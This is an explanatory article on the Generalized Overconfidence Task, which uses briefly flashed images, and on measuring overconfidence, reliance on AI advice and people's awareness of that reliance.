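# Measuring overconfidence with briefly flashed images, and what it shows about people's awareness of their reliance on AI advice

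## What do overconfidence, reliance and awareness of reliance mean?

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds what a person's performance or knowledge justifies. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people questions and comparing how well they did with how well they think they did. In the Generalized Overconfidence Task, a test of this kind that Binnendyk and Pennycook published in 2024, people try to recognise briefly flashed images and then estimate how many they got right. The test is meant to identify people who overrate themselves in general, not just on a particular subject. Researchers who study advice from AI systems have found a different kind of misjudgement, in which people are wrong about how much the advice influenced them. The two may or may not go together, and asking whether they do requires careful wording.

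Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people twelve faces for half a second and had them judge whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each person then saw an AI system's answer to the same question and could keep or change their own. Suppose a woman in this experiment answers "more happy", sees that the AI's answer is "more sad", and switches. At the end of the session she tells the experimenter that the AI hardly mattered. (The remark is hypothetical. Glickman and Sharot put their question about influence to people in a separate experiment, with moving dots.)

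An experimenter can measure her overconfidence by comparing her estimated score at reading faces with her real score. Comparing her answers with and without the AI's advice shows how much she relied on it. Comparing her account of the AI's influence with the measured influence shows whether she is aware of that reliance. She could be right about her skill and wrong about the AI's influence, or the other way round.

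### Three forms of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers several errors that researchers long treated as one. Moore and Healy distinguished three of them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

Overestimation means believing that one's score is higher than it is. A student who gets three questions right on a ten-question quiz but thinks he got five has overestimated his score by two. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation.

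Overplacement means overestimating one's rank among other people. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) gives the example of someone who thinks she scored 8 and that other people averaged 7, when both she and the others scored 7. She has overplaced herself by one point. If she had scored one point more than the others, her belief that she was a point ahead would have been correct.

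Overprecision means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer, for example a lowest and highest plausible length for the Nile. About nine in ten of these ranges should contain the right answer, but Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that as few as half do.

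The same person can be overconfident in one of these ways and underconfident in another. Prims and Moore describe a student who is sure that she scored below 60% on an exam and came last in the class, when she actually scored 75% and placed near the average. She underestimated her score and underplaced herself, but she was also overprecise, because she was sure of something false. Whether she is "overconfident" therefore depends on which form is meant.

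Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person says "70% sure" about a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. Calibration is different from skill. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can be perfectly calibrated by guessing at every yes-or-no question and reporting 50% confidence each time.

Many tests, including the Generalized Overconfidence Task, use two-choice questions, where exactly one of the two answers is right. Someone who guesses on ten such questions will get 5 right on average, which is called the chance level. A person who scores 5 has therefore shown no skill, and one who believes she got 7 right is claiming two more correct answers than the chance level. A guesser can score above or below that level, and will get 7 or more right about 17% of the time.

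Two-choice questions also create a measurement problem if the researcher asks for confidence after every item. Moore and Healy discuss a 1977 experiment in which people said whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely their answer was to be right, from 50% to 100%. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy, but we cannot tell whether this was overestimation (thinking you did better than you did) or overprecision (being more certain than you should be), because being too sure of a single answer is both. Moore and Healy reduce this mixing by asking people to estimate their score over a whole set of questions. The Generalized Overconfidence Task asks for one such estimate at the end, so it measures overestimation and provides no direct evidence on overplacement or overprecision.

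### The hard-easy effect

People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it makes it much harder to tell whether one person is more overconfident than another.

Moore and Healy had 82 students take eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes within 90 minutes. The students slightly underestimated their scores on the easy quizzes, averaging 8.86 correct answers but believing they had 8.64. They overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes, where they averaged 0.71 and believed they had 1.50.

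No vanity is needed to produce this pattern. People who have just finished a quiz have only a rough impression of how they did, and a sensible person with a rough impression leans partly on what she expected beforehand. Moore and Healy write the resulting belief as a weighted average:

estimated score = a × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − a) × (impression of one's performance)

where *a* lies between 0 and 1, and is larger the vaguer the impression. Take two people who both expected 5 out of 10, whose impressions happen to be accurate, and who both give their expectation a weight of one quarter. The one who really scored 9 will estimate 8. The one who really scored 1 will estimate 2. Subtract the real scores, and the first looks underconfident by a point and the second overconfident by a point, although they reasoned in exactly the same way from the same expectation. The difference between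 them is skill.

Prims and Moore produced the effect by changing only the marking rule. Their participants looked at ten photographs and guessed each person's weight. A guess counted as correct if it was within 40 pounds of the truth for one group, and within 3 pounds for the other. The lenient group underestimated its score by 1.93 points on average, and the strict group overestimated by 1.35. The marking rule is unlikely to have changed how modest or boastful the participants were.

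Overplacement shows the opposite pattern. People know even less about other people's scores than about their own, so they rely even more on what they expected beforehand when they guess how others did. After a hard quiz, they overestimate their own score, overestimate everyone else's by more, and conclude that they did worse than the rest. In the weight-guessing experiment, the lenient group overplaced itself by 0.38 points and the strict group underplaced itself by 0.29.

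Luck makes comparisons between individuals even less reliable. Suppose two people guess their way through a ten-question test and both believe they got 6, but one scores 7 and the other 4. By the usual subtraction, the first has underestimated by one and the second has overestimated by two, even though they hold the same belief. The Generalized Overconfidence Task is designed to avoid this problem. Its images are so hard to recognise that people's estimates are almost unrelated to their accuracy, so researchers who use the task treat the estimate itself as the sign of overconfidence.

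### Reliance on advice

Reliance is the extent to which advice changes a person's answer from what it would have been without the advice. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure them, because a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of reliance. If the woman in the faces experiment had answered "more sad" from the start, her final answer would have matched the AI's without the AI having influenced her. Raees and Papangelis note more generally that counting agreements gives no information about how advice influenced people. To measure that influence, a researcher needs some evidence of what people would have answered alone, and the simplest kind is an answer given before the advice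 appears.

When people give an answer before they receive advice, the influence of the advice is often plain. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with a voice assistant, 81 participants chose a diagnosis, heard the AI's recommendation and could then revise. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed them. Glickman and Sharot's participants switched on 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those in which it agreed. People sometimes change their minds without advice, but in a supplementary experiment with no partner they did so on about 4% of trials, so second thoughts can explain only a small part of the switching after disagreement.

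Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The woman who switched to "more sad" over-relied if the faces were more happy. If they were more sad, she was right to switch, and keeping her first answer would have been under-reliance. There is reason to suspect she over-relied, because the AI in that experiment had learned a bias from human answers and labelled about 65% of the displays "more sad" when only half of them were.

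Some decisions have no correct answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three stocks that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. Of these people, 47.1% changed their ranking. Rahman and colleagues could measure how far the rankings moved towards the AI's, but it is unclear what would count as over-reliance or under-reliance here, because several rankings were defensible.

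### Awareness of reliance

The awareness gap is a person's reported reliance minus their measured reliance, so it is negative when the AI influenced them more than they say. The woman who said that the AI hardly mattered would have a negative gap on that trial.

The gap is harder to measure than to define, because the two quantities being subtracted must measure the same thing. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary shifted opinions more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". That is a reasonable reading, but helpfulness and influence are different, and a shopper could find a summary useless while knowing that it had put her off the product.

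A feeling of ownership has even less to do with the gap. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, interviewed people who had judged moral dilemmas after hearing an AI's answer and its reasons. One of them admitted that there had been "something of a hint" and also said "I felt that the authorship was mine". These two statements are consistent because people can take advice, know that they took it, and rightly regard the decision as theirs.

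A more direct question is whether people would have answered the same way without the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked this of people who had read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. 80% said their judgment would have been the same. Yet the judgments they said they would have made alone still leaned towards the advice they had received. The advice was assigned at random, so this should not have happened if they had been able to discount it. This is good evidence that some people in the group were mistaken, but we can't tell which ones, because nobody gave an answer before reading the advice.

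People are sometimes aware of an AI's influence on them. When the AI in Rahman and colleagues' experiment tailored its arguments to people's circumstances and values, they moved further towards its ranking and reported feeling more influenced.

The Generalized Overconfidence Task measures how people estimate their own skill at a visual task. It involves no advice, so its score cannot show whether a person relies on AI, relies on it too much, or notices doing so. Someone with a very high score might ignore AI advice altogether because she thinks highly of her own judgment, and accurately report that it had no effect on her, while someone with a modest score might follow the AI constantly without realizing it.

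The test can help answer the narrower question of whether people who overrate themselves in general also misjudge their use of advice. There is some reason to suspect that they do. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the other participants, and while 80% thought their own judgment would have been the same without advice, they expected this of only 67% of the others. Krügel and colleagues remark that this overconfidence fits with people underestimating the chatbot's influence. But these group percentages would be the same if the people with the highest opinion of themselves saw the influence most clearly. To find out, a researcher would need each person's overconfidence score and awareness gap.

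## How does the flashed-image test work?

Researchers usually score a person's overconfidence by subtracting the result she got from the result she thinks she got. In an example from *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* (2026), a participant who solves 12 of 18 puzzles (66.7%) and is 80% confident on average is overconfident by 13.3 percentage points. This difference score adequately describes how a group did, but it works badly for comparing individuals, because someone can get a high score either by rating herself highly or by doing poorly. The Generalized Overconfidence Task is meant to measure how highly people rate themselves without also measuring how well they do.

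### Why low scorers look overconfident

Overconfidence is calculated by subtracting a person's score from her estimate of it, so anything that lowers her score raises her apparent overconfidence. If people's estimates are unrelated to their scores, and both vary equally from person to person, the difference has a correlation of −0.71 with the score. In practice, better performers usually give somewhat higher estimates. This weakens the correlation, but it disappears only if estimates rise point for point with scores. So a researcher who finds that overconfident people hold more false beliefs may only have found that people who do badly on tests hold more false beliefs.

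Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, had 593 American adults judge 18 headlines about cancer, 12 accurate and 6 inaccurate. Participants then rated how well they had done compared with other Americans, from 1 (the very bottom) to 100 (the very top). The researchers subtracted each person's actual percentile from this self-rating to measure overplacement, a form of overconfidence. Participants had also agreed to let a survey company record their web browsing, so the researchers could see who visited health sites of low credibility.

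The self-ratings varied little with performance. On average, people in the worst-performing quarter placed themselves at the 60th percentile, those in the middle of the range placed themselves at about the same level, and those in the best-performing quarter placed themselves at the 71st. Overconfidence, calculated as the self-rated percentile minus the actual one, averaged 47 points in the worst quarter and −17 in the best. The worst performers were therefore measured as 64 points more overconfident than the best, although they had rated themselves 11 points lower.

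By this measure, overconfident people were more likely to visit the low-credibility sites and were worse at telling true from false statements about what causes cancer. A person whose overconfidence was one standard deviation higher did 0.38 standard deviations worse on those statements. (The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average.) But when Lyons and colleagues entered the self-rating and the actual percentile as separate predictors, the association was 0.48 for actual performance and −0.01 for the self-rating, so people's self-ratings predicted practically nothing once their actual performance was taken into account. The result for website visits was similar.

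Lyons and colleagues also asked people how many of the 18 headlines they had judged correctly, which is closer to what the Generalized Overconfidence Task asks. The median participant underestimated their score by one. The difference between estimated and actual scores was not associated with the website visits or the false beliefs, but the actual score was associated with both. Lyons and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in this domain is probably a symptom of poor performance and not a cause of people's behavior. The data are correlational, so they can't establish causation, but they give little reason to think that people's self-image led to the visits or the false beliefs.

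*Individual differences in overconfidence* (Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024) shows the problem even more clearly. Binnendyk and Pennycook gave 302 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with an obvious answer that is wrong. (If you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? The obvious answer is first, but the correct answer is second.) People who thought they had done well tended to believe slightly less in conspiracy theories, with a correlation of −0.16. People who had actually done well also believed in them less, with a correlation of −0.32. Yet the estimated score minus the actual score correlated positively with conspiracy belief, at 0.18. The reported correlations imply that among people with equal scores, the estimate had almost no association with conspiracy belief, and that the slight association was negative. Someone who saw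 only the 0.18 figure would miss this and conclude that an inflated view of one's reasoning goes with believing in conspiracies.

Researchers can deal with this statistically, by testing whether confidence predicts an outcome among people who performed equally well. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of beliefs about blackjack strategy, correlated people's confidence with several outcomes while controlling for the percentage of questions they got right. It calls what remains "unjustified confidence". This is better than subtracting, but a short quiz measures skill only roughly, so some of the remaining confidence still reflects real skill. Lyons and colleagues, who also separated confidence from performance statistically, point out that their method assumes equal measurement error in self-ratings and performance, which is unlikely to be true.

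Binnendyk and Pennycook looked for a task in which people would have no good reason to expect to do well, no way of telling how well they were doing, and no relevant experience to go by. Someone who has always been good at mathematics might give a high estimate of her score on a mathematics test, and she might be right. If some people still think they did well on a task that offers no such reasons, Binnendyk and Pennycook argue, it is probably because they think they are good at mental tasks in general.

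### The images

The task uses "adversarial" images, which researchers originally made to fool image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel" to pictures. Binnendyk and Pennycook took the idea of showing such images to people from Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), which used several kinds. Some were ordinary photographs or handwritten digits with small alterations that made a classifier mislabel them. Others, called fooling images, were meaningless patterns that a classifier labeled as familiar objects. For example, it might label a set of slanting lines as a baseball, or a colorful picture resembling television static as an armadillo.

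At least some of the images in the Generalized Overconfidence Task are probably static-like, because its answer options include armadillo, robin and centipede, which are labels that Zhou and Firestone mention for such images. These images aren't photographs of the objects named, so the "correct" answer is the label that the classifier gave.

Zhou and Firestone found that people can recognise something in these pictures, at least when they have time to look. They showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the label the classifier had chosen and another taken at random from the other images. The participants had to guess which label was the classifier's. They picked the right one 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and 98% of them did better than chance.

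Zhou and Firestone ran the experiment again with the classifier's second choice as the alternative, so that people had to decide between, for example, "bagel" and "pretzel". This tested whether people had been using crude cues, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob because bagels are that color. Most people still tended to agree with the classifier's first choice, and they did so for 71% of the images, down from 94%. In a test using the images that look like static, people saw eight of them together and had to find the one that matched a label, and 81% of participants did better than chance.

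These people could look for as long as they liked, and Zhou and Firestone discarded the data of anyone who typically answered in less than a second, because they took such people to be just clicking through. Binnendyk and Pennycook needed a task in which people have little information to base their answers on. The images alone would not have provided that, so they made them harder to see by showing each one only for a moment. Their participants got about 59% right. The drop from 74% may not be due to the flash alone, because the two experiments also used different sets of images and different wrong answers.

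### What a participant does

A participant sees ten images, one at a time and in random order. Each appears for what Binnendyk and Pennycook describe only as "a fraction of a second". Another team later used the test and showed each image for 0.25 seconds. Anyone who wants to match the original exactly can check the survey file Binnendyk and Pennycook posted online.

After the image disappears, the participant sees a question with two possible answers, such as "Was that a chimpanzee or a baseball player?" She has to choose one, even if she saw only a blur of color. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2024) reproduce the chimpanzee question on a poster and give the correct answer as the chimpanzee. In some of the other pairs, the options have little in common: centipede or crayon, apple or robin, mug or bubble, armadillo or basketball, fire station or confectionery.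 The rest are more alike: barn or greenhouse, horse or golden retriever, parking meter or stop sign, eel or tiger shark.

After the tenth image, she reads that there were only two options each time, and that people who guessed randomly would have got 5 out of 10 right on average. She then enters a number from 0 to 5 for how many images she thinks she identified correctly "beyond the chance level of 5, if any". This number is her performance estimate. Entering 0 means she thinks she did no better than someone guessing, and entering 2 means she thinks she got 7 right.

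The phrasing is odd because a simpler question had failed. In earlier work, Pennycook had asked people how many images they got right, and most answered zero. Taken literally, that answer is very strange, because someone who guesses on ten two-choice questions has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all wrong. The people who said zero presumably meant that they hadn't recognised any of the images, which could well have been true.

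Their answers also made everyone else's hard to interpret. Suppose a man answers 5. He may be claiming to have recognised five images despite seeing very little. Or he may have recognised nothing and worked out that guessing would get him about 5, in which case his answer is right. Either way, a researcher who counted high answers as overconfident would have rated him more overconfident than people who answered 0. With the new wording, people who think they recognised nothing enter 0, whether or not they have worked out what guessing would get them. Binnendyk and Pennycook say the change does not appear to have affected how well the answers predict other things.

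A limitation of the new question is that people can't report believing they did worse than chance. Someone who thinks she got only 3 right has to enter 0, and the researcher will treat her as believing she got 5. This raises the average estimate, but it matters little for finding the people who rate themselves highest.

### Scoring the answers

Because the estimate counts from the chance level, Binnendyk and Pennycook add 5 to it before subtracting the number of correct answers:

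overconfidence = 5 + performance estimate − correct answers

Someone who enters 2 and gets 6 right has an overconfidence score of 5 + 2 − 6 = 1. In the first study, the average entry was 1.79 and the average number of correct answers was 5.93, which gives an average overconfidence of 5 + 1.79 − 5.93 = 0.86, matching the reported figure. People overestimated their scores by a little under one image on average, though part of this may come from the rule that nobody could enter less than 0.

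This is still a difference score, but it has a different defect from the others. Subtracting the score on an ordinary test makes the result depend on people's skill, whereas this test involves so little skill that subtracting the score mostly makes the result depend on luck.

If someone guesses on all ten images, her number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.58. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers, 45 have 8 right, 10 have 9 right and one has all 10 right, so the chance of getting 8 or more right is 56/1,024, or about 5%. In a study of 300 people who all guessed, about 16 would score 8 or higher.

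Now suppose that all of these guessers enter 2, because they all think they got 7 right. Their overconfidence scores still differ widely:

| Correct answers | Chance of this result when guessing | Overconfidence score of someone who enters 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 5.5% | 5 or more |
| 3 | 11.7% | 4 |
| 4 | 20.5% | 3 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 2 |
| 6 | 20.5% | 1 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 0 |
| 8 or more | 5.5% | −1 or less |

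Purely by luck, more than one in ten of them would look perfectly calibrated, and about one in twenty would look underconfident.

Real participants did slightly better than guessers, but their scores also seem to have varied mostly because of luck. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's first study, the standard deviation was 1.66 for the estimates and 2.45 for the overconfidence scores. Squaring these gives variances of about 2.8 and 6.0, so differences in what people believed account for less than half of the variation in overconfidence scores. The rest came from the number of correct answers. The same figures imply that the number of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5. Luck alone would produce almost exactly that if everyone had the same 59% chance on each image, which leaves hardly any room for differences in ability. When Binnendyk and Pennycook tested people again after 15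 days with different images, those who had done well the first time were no more likely than others to do well the second time.

This kind of noise makes real relationships harder to detect. For example, if the performance estimate has a correlation of 0.30 with some other trait, and estimates vary as much as they did in the first study, subtracting a score that is pure luck would shrink the correlation to about 0.22. A researcher would then need nearly twice as many participants to detect it.

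### Using the estimate alone

Binnendyk and Pennycook therefore recommend leaving out the number of correct answers and using people's estimates of their own performance as the measure of overconfidence. This wouldn't make sense on most tests, because an estimate alone shows only confidence, and many people who gave high estimates would have earned high scores.

Scoring this test by the estimate alone is reasonable because people who give high estimates do no better than people who give low ones. In the same study, estimates and scores had a correlation of 0.57 on the numeracy test and 0.35 on the Cognitive Reflection Test. On the flashed images the correlation was −0.17, so people who thought they had done well had done slightly worse. This negative correlation was statistically significant, but it did not replicate. The correlation was −0.02 in the second study and between 0.03 and 0.06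 in the next four test sessions. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, used a version with six images and also found −0.02, among 503 people. They too scored the test by the estimate alone.

The result depends on the task, so it doesn't show that people are generally unaware of how well they perform. A researcher who uses new images, shows them for longer or changes the answer options should check the correlation again. If it is clearly positive, some people have noticed that they are doing well, and their high estimates may be justified.

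Researchers can also use the estimate to rank people, but it doesn't show that any one of them is wrong. A man who enters 1 believes he got 6 right, which is about the average score. A woman who enters 3 and happens to score 8 is right about her score. But she had no better grounds for entering 3 than the people who entered 0, and she would probably score about 6 if she took the test again with similar images.

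Shorter versions of the test need a different reminder about guessing. Someone who guesses averages 3 correct with six images but 2.5 with five, which is awkward to explain to participants. Binnendyk and Pennycook used five images per session when they tested people twice, and in a question about other people's scores they gave the chance level as "about 2". Using six or ten images avoids the need to round.

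### The recommended version

A single estimate from 0 to 5 is a coarse measurement because it can take only six values. Someone who hesitates between 1 and 2 will rank quite differently among the participants depending on which they choose. In their last study, Binnendyk and Pennycook also asked people after each image, "How confident are you that you are correct?", with a slider from 0 to 100. The average of these ratings is a person's item confidence. It was more consistent over 15 days than the estimate (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.53), probably because it averages several answers to the same question. They now recommend collecting both measures.

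The two can't simply be added, because item confidence runs to 100 and the estimate only to 5, so the estimate would hardly count. The solution is to standardise them first. For each measure, the researcher subtracts the average of all participants and divides by the standard deviation. The combined score is the average of the two results:

combined score = ½ × (standardised item confidence + standardised performance estimate)

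Suppose, using invented figures, that participants' item confidence averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, and their estimates average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.6. A woman with an item confidence of 50 is half a standard deviation above average on that measure. If she entered an estimate of 4 at the end, her estimate is 1.25 standard deviations above average. Her combined score is (0.5 + 1.25) / 2, or about 0.88. The score does not depend on how many images she got right.

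Combining the two measures makes sense only if they are related but not interchangeable, as they seem to be. Their correlation in the last study was 0.52. Some people evidently feel unsure about every image and still think they did well overall, or the reverse.

The combined score shows where a person stands relative to the other participants in the same study. The average score is always 0, however overconfident or underconfident the group is as a whole. Researchers therefore need the raw estimates to show that people in general are overconfident, or to compare the averages of two studies that each standardised their own data.

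Item confidence also mixes overestimation with overprecision, which the single estimate avoids. A high combined score is therefore a less clear sign of overestimation than a high estimate.

It may also bring back the problem with zero. A participant who saw nothing and picked "eel" at random has a 50% chance of being right. She should set the slider to 50 if she reads it as a probability, but she may well set it to 0 if she reads it as asking how confident she feels. Two people who are equally aware that they are guessing could therefore give very different ratings, and standardising the ratings would not remove the difference. The reminder that guessers get half the answers right comes only at the end of the test, after people have made all their ratings. A researcher could instead show it before the first image and explain that 50 on the slider means a pure guess, but would need to check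 that the changed test still works.

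## How consistent is the score, and what does it predict?

Researchers can score the Generalized Overconfidence Task by the estimate alone only if people can't tell how well they did. Binnendyk and Pennycook checked this in four validation studies, all with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Correlation between estimated and actual scores |
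|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 302 | Ten images, a reasoning test, a numeracy test, and questions about beliefs | −0.17 |
| 1b | 499 | Ten images, then questionnaires on personality and thinking style | −0.02 |
| 2a | 299, of whom 251 completed both sessions | Five images, and five others 15 days later, with the other tests each time | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 2b | 300, of whom 241 returned | The same as 2a, with a confidence rating after each answer | 0.03 to 0.06 |

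A correlation from 300 people can easily be 0.11 too high or too low, so these figures are consistent with a slight link between estimates and scores, but not with one as strong as on the numeracy test. The one clearly negative correlation, in Study 1a, doesn't undermine the test. It means that people who gave high estimates tended to do slightly worse than the rest, so they had even less reason to rate themselves highly.

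Participants did better than chance, so some of them must have seen something some of the time, but this didn't help them judge whether they had done well or badly.

### Stability over 15 days

If the estimate reflects a general tendency to overrate oneself, people who give high estimates should give them again two weeks later. In Studies 2a and 2b, each session used a different half of the ten images, so nobody could do better the second time by remembering the pictures.

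People's estimates of how many flashed images they got right had a correlation of 0.54 between the two sessions in Study 2a and 0.53 in Study 2b, while the numbers they actually got right had correlations of 0.05 and 0.01. This is the best evidence that the test measures something about the person other than skill, because people showed no lasting differences in skill that their estimates could reflect. Estimates on the numeracy test were even more stable (0.65 and 0.63), but actual scores were fairly stable too (0.42 and 0.35), so some people may have given high estimates both times because they were good at arithmetic.

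With a correlation of 0.54, people's rankings can still change a lot between the two measurements. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 68% of the people in the upper half the first time would be in the upper half again, compared with 50% by chance. The score is consistent enough to compare groups, but not to label a particular person overconfident from one answer.

Item confidence was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.77. At that level, about 78% of people would stay in the same half when retested. The two established questionnaires in the same studies were similarly consistent, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.77. Using more images would probably not raise the correlation for item confidence much, because people's ratings of different images in Study 2b already agreed very closely (an internal consistency of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Most of the remaining inconsistency seems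 to come from people feeling more or less confident on different days.

Binnendyk and Pennycook conclude that the estimate on the image task is a more reliable measure of overconfidence than the usual difference between estimated and actual scores on other tests. Over the 15 days, that difference had correlations of 0.42 and 0.36 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and 0.37 and 0.18 on the numeracy test. The comparison slightly favors the image task because it sets a plain estimate against two difference scores. When Binnendyk and Pennycook also subtracted the number of correct answers on the image task, its correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.32, no better than those for the Cognitive Reflection Test.

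The evidence on stability has some gaps. Nobody in these studies took the full ten-image version twice. Fifteen days between tests is short enough for some people to remember the number they entered, and too short to show whether the tendency lasts for years. People's estimates of how *other* participants had done were almost as stable (0.51) as their estimates of their own scores, so a stable answer doesn't necessarily reflect a stable opinion of oneself.

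### What goes with a high estimate

A stable score is only interesting if it relates to something beyond the test. In Study 1a, participants did the image task and the two other tests, then answered several sets of questions, most of which tested how readily they accepted weak claims.

Participants rated twelve conspiracy theories, such as the theory that the moon landings were staged, from completely false to completely true. They rated the profundity of five randomly generated sentences, including "As you self-actualize, you will enter into infinite empathy that transcends understanding". Psychologists call the tendency to find such sentences profound bullshit receptivity. Participants also judged the accuracy of twelve news headlines, half of them true. They said how familiar they were with fifteen names and terms, three of which, like "Queen Alberta", were made up. This familiarity question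 measures overclaiming, or claiming to know things one can't know. They also answered six questions about intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one's views may be wrong.

The table gives the correlations with the estimate on the flashed images and, for comparison, with overconfidence and actual scores on the other two tests. Overconfidence here is the estimated score minus the actual score, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

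| | Estimate, flashed images | Overconfidence, reasoning test | Overconfidence, numeracy test | Actual score, reasoning test | Actual score, numeracy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| Receptivity to pseudo-profound sentences | 0.34 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.11 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Overclaiming | 0.30 | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.23 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
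| Claiming to know made-up items | 0.18 | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.19 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.10 (n.s.) |
| Telling true from false headlines | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Intellectual humility | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.12 | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |

For conspiracy beliefs and pseudo-profound sentences, the estimate on the images was clearly a better predictor than the other two measures of overconfidence. For headlines and overclaiming, its lead over numeracy overconfidence is small enough to be sampling error. More surprisingly, this single estimate, made after about a minute of guessing at blurry pictures, predicted most of these outcomes about as well as people's actual scores on reasoning and arithmetic tests did.

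People who thought they had done well on the images believed more in conspiracy theories. Belief was slightly lower among people who gave high estimates of their performance on the reasoning test, and those estimates were partly justified.

For the 0.30 correlation with overclaiming, Binnendyk and Pennycook scored how well people distinguished real items from made-up ones, then reversed the score so that a worse result counted as more overclaiming. Someone who has never heard of many of the real items therefore also gets a higher score, even if she doesn't claim to know any of the made-up ones. The number of made-up items people said they knew measures overclaiming more directly, and its correlation with the estimate was only 0.18.

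Intellectual humility had no clear association with the estimate, although one might expect overconfident people to be less humble. People described themselves on the humility questionnaire, and those who overrate their abilities may overrate their humility too. That would explain the result, but Study 1a can't test it.

Psychologists commonly call a correlation of 0.3 medium-sized. The correlation between people's estimates and conspiracy belief is 0.34, so the estimates account for about 12% of the variation in that belief. If we split people into two halves by their estimates, about 61% of the upper half would also be in the upper half for conspiracy belief, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. About 59% of the upper half would be worse than the median at telling true headlines from false ones. A difference of this size is easy to see in a study of several hundred people, but it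 is nearly useless for guessing what any one of them believes.

Some of the results held up in the later validation studies. In Study 2a, the estimate's correlation with receptivity to pseudo-profound sentences was 0.25 in one session, 0.30 in the other, and 0.34 when the two were combined. Its correlation with overclaiming was 0.34 and 0.31 in the separate sessions and 0.38 combined. In Study 2b, the estimate's correlation with receptivity was 0.42. The recommended score, which adds item confidence, correlated at 0.51 with receptivity and at 0.46 with the number of made-up items people claimed to know. Only Study 1a included conspiracy beliefs and headlines, so further support for those two results has to come from other research.

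The second session of Study 2b also included a much simpler measure, a three-question Overconfidence Test. One question describes a hundred people guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar, with prizes for the ten closest, and asks how likely you are to win. This test predicted receptivity and overclaiming about as well as the estimate did (0.33 and 0.34, against 0.37 for both), and it predicted claims to know made-up items better (0.46 against 0.34). The images may still be the better choice for a researcher who wants to compare people's answers with their actual performance, but these data don't show that the images predict more.

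In Study 1b, each participant completed some of a set of questionnaires on personality and thinking style, to test whether these traits overlapped with the overconfidence score. The score correlated most strongly with dogmatism and closed-minded thinking, at 0.26 each. Its correlations with narcissism and belief in one's own effectiveness were both 0.16. All of these correlations are much too weak for the image task to merely duplicate an existing questionnaire.

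Binnendyk and Pennycook found in their pooled data from four studies that men gave higher estimates than women (2.19 against 1.88 images above chance) and Republicans gave higher estimates than Democrats (2.38 against 2.00). Less educated and more conservative people also tended to give higher estimates. These differences are small compared with the estimates' standard deviation of about 1.7, but they could mislead a researcher whose outcome also varies with politics or education. People who failed attention checks did not give reliably higher estimates, so it is less likely that high scores mostly come from careless clicking.

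### Conspiracy beliefs in a larger set of studies

The link with conspiracy beliefs also appears in research by Pennycook, Binnendyk and David Rand. Dolan (2025), in *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*, describes eight studies with a total of 4,181 American participants. Participants took tests of perception, numerical reasoning and understanding of risk, and estimated how well they had done. In one test, they guessed what hard-to-identify images showed. Those who thought they had done well on the images were more likely to believe in conspiracy theories, even after the researchers accounted for narcissism and the need to feel unique.

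Overconfidence was not related to belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the government's surveillance of civil rights leaders. This helps rule out the possibility that the correlation arose because some people give high answers to any survey question, since they would have agreed with the true conspiracies too.

Believers also greatly overestimated how many people agreed with them. On average, only 12% of participants believed a given false theory, but those who did thought they were in the majority 93% of the time. The most overconfident participants, who were also more likely to believe the theories, overestimated agreement the most.

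These studies add many participants, but they aren't very independent of the validation work. Binnendyk and Pennycook worked on both projects, and their validation paper already cites the conspiracy research as a 2022 manuscript. All the participants came from online platforms, which people who deeply distrust institutions may avoid.

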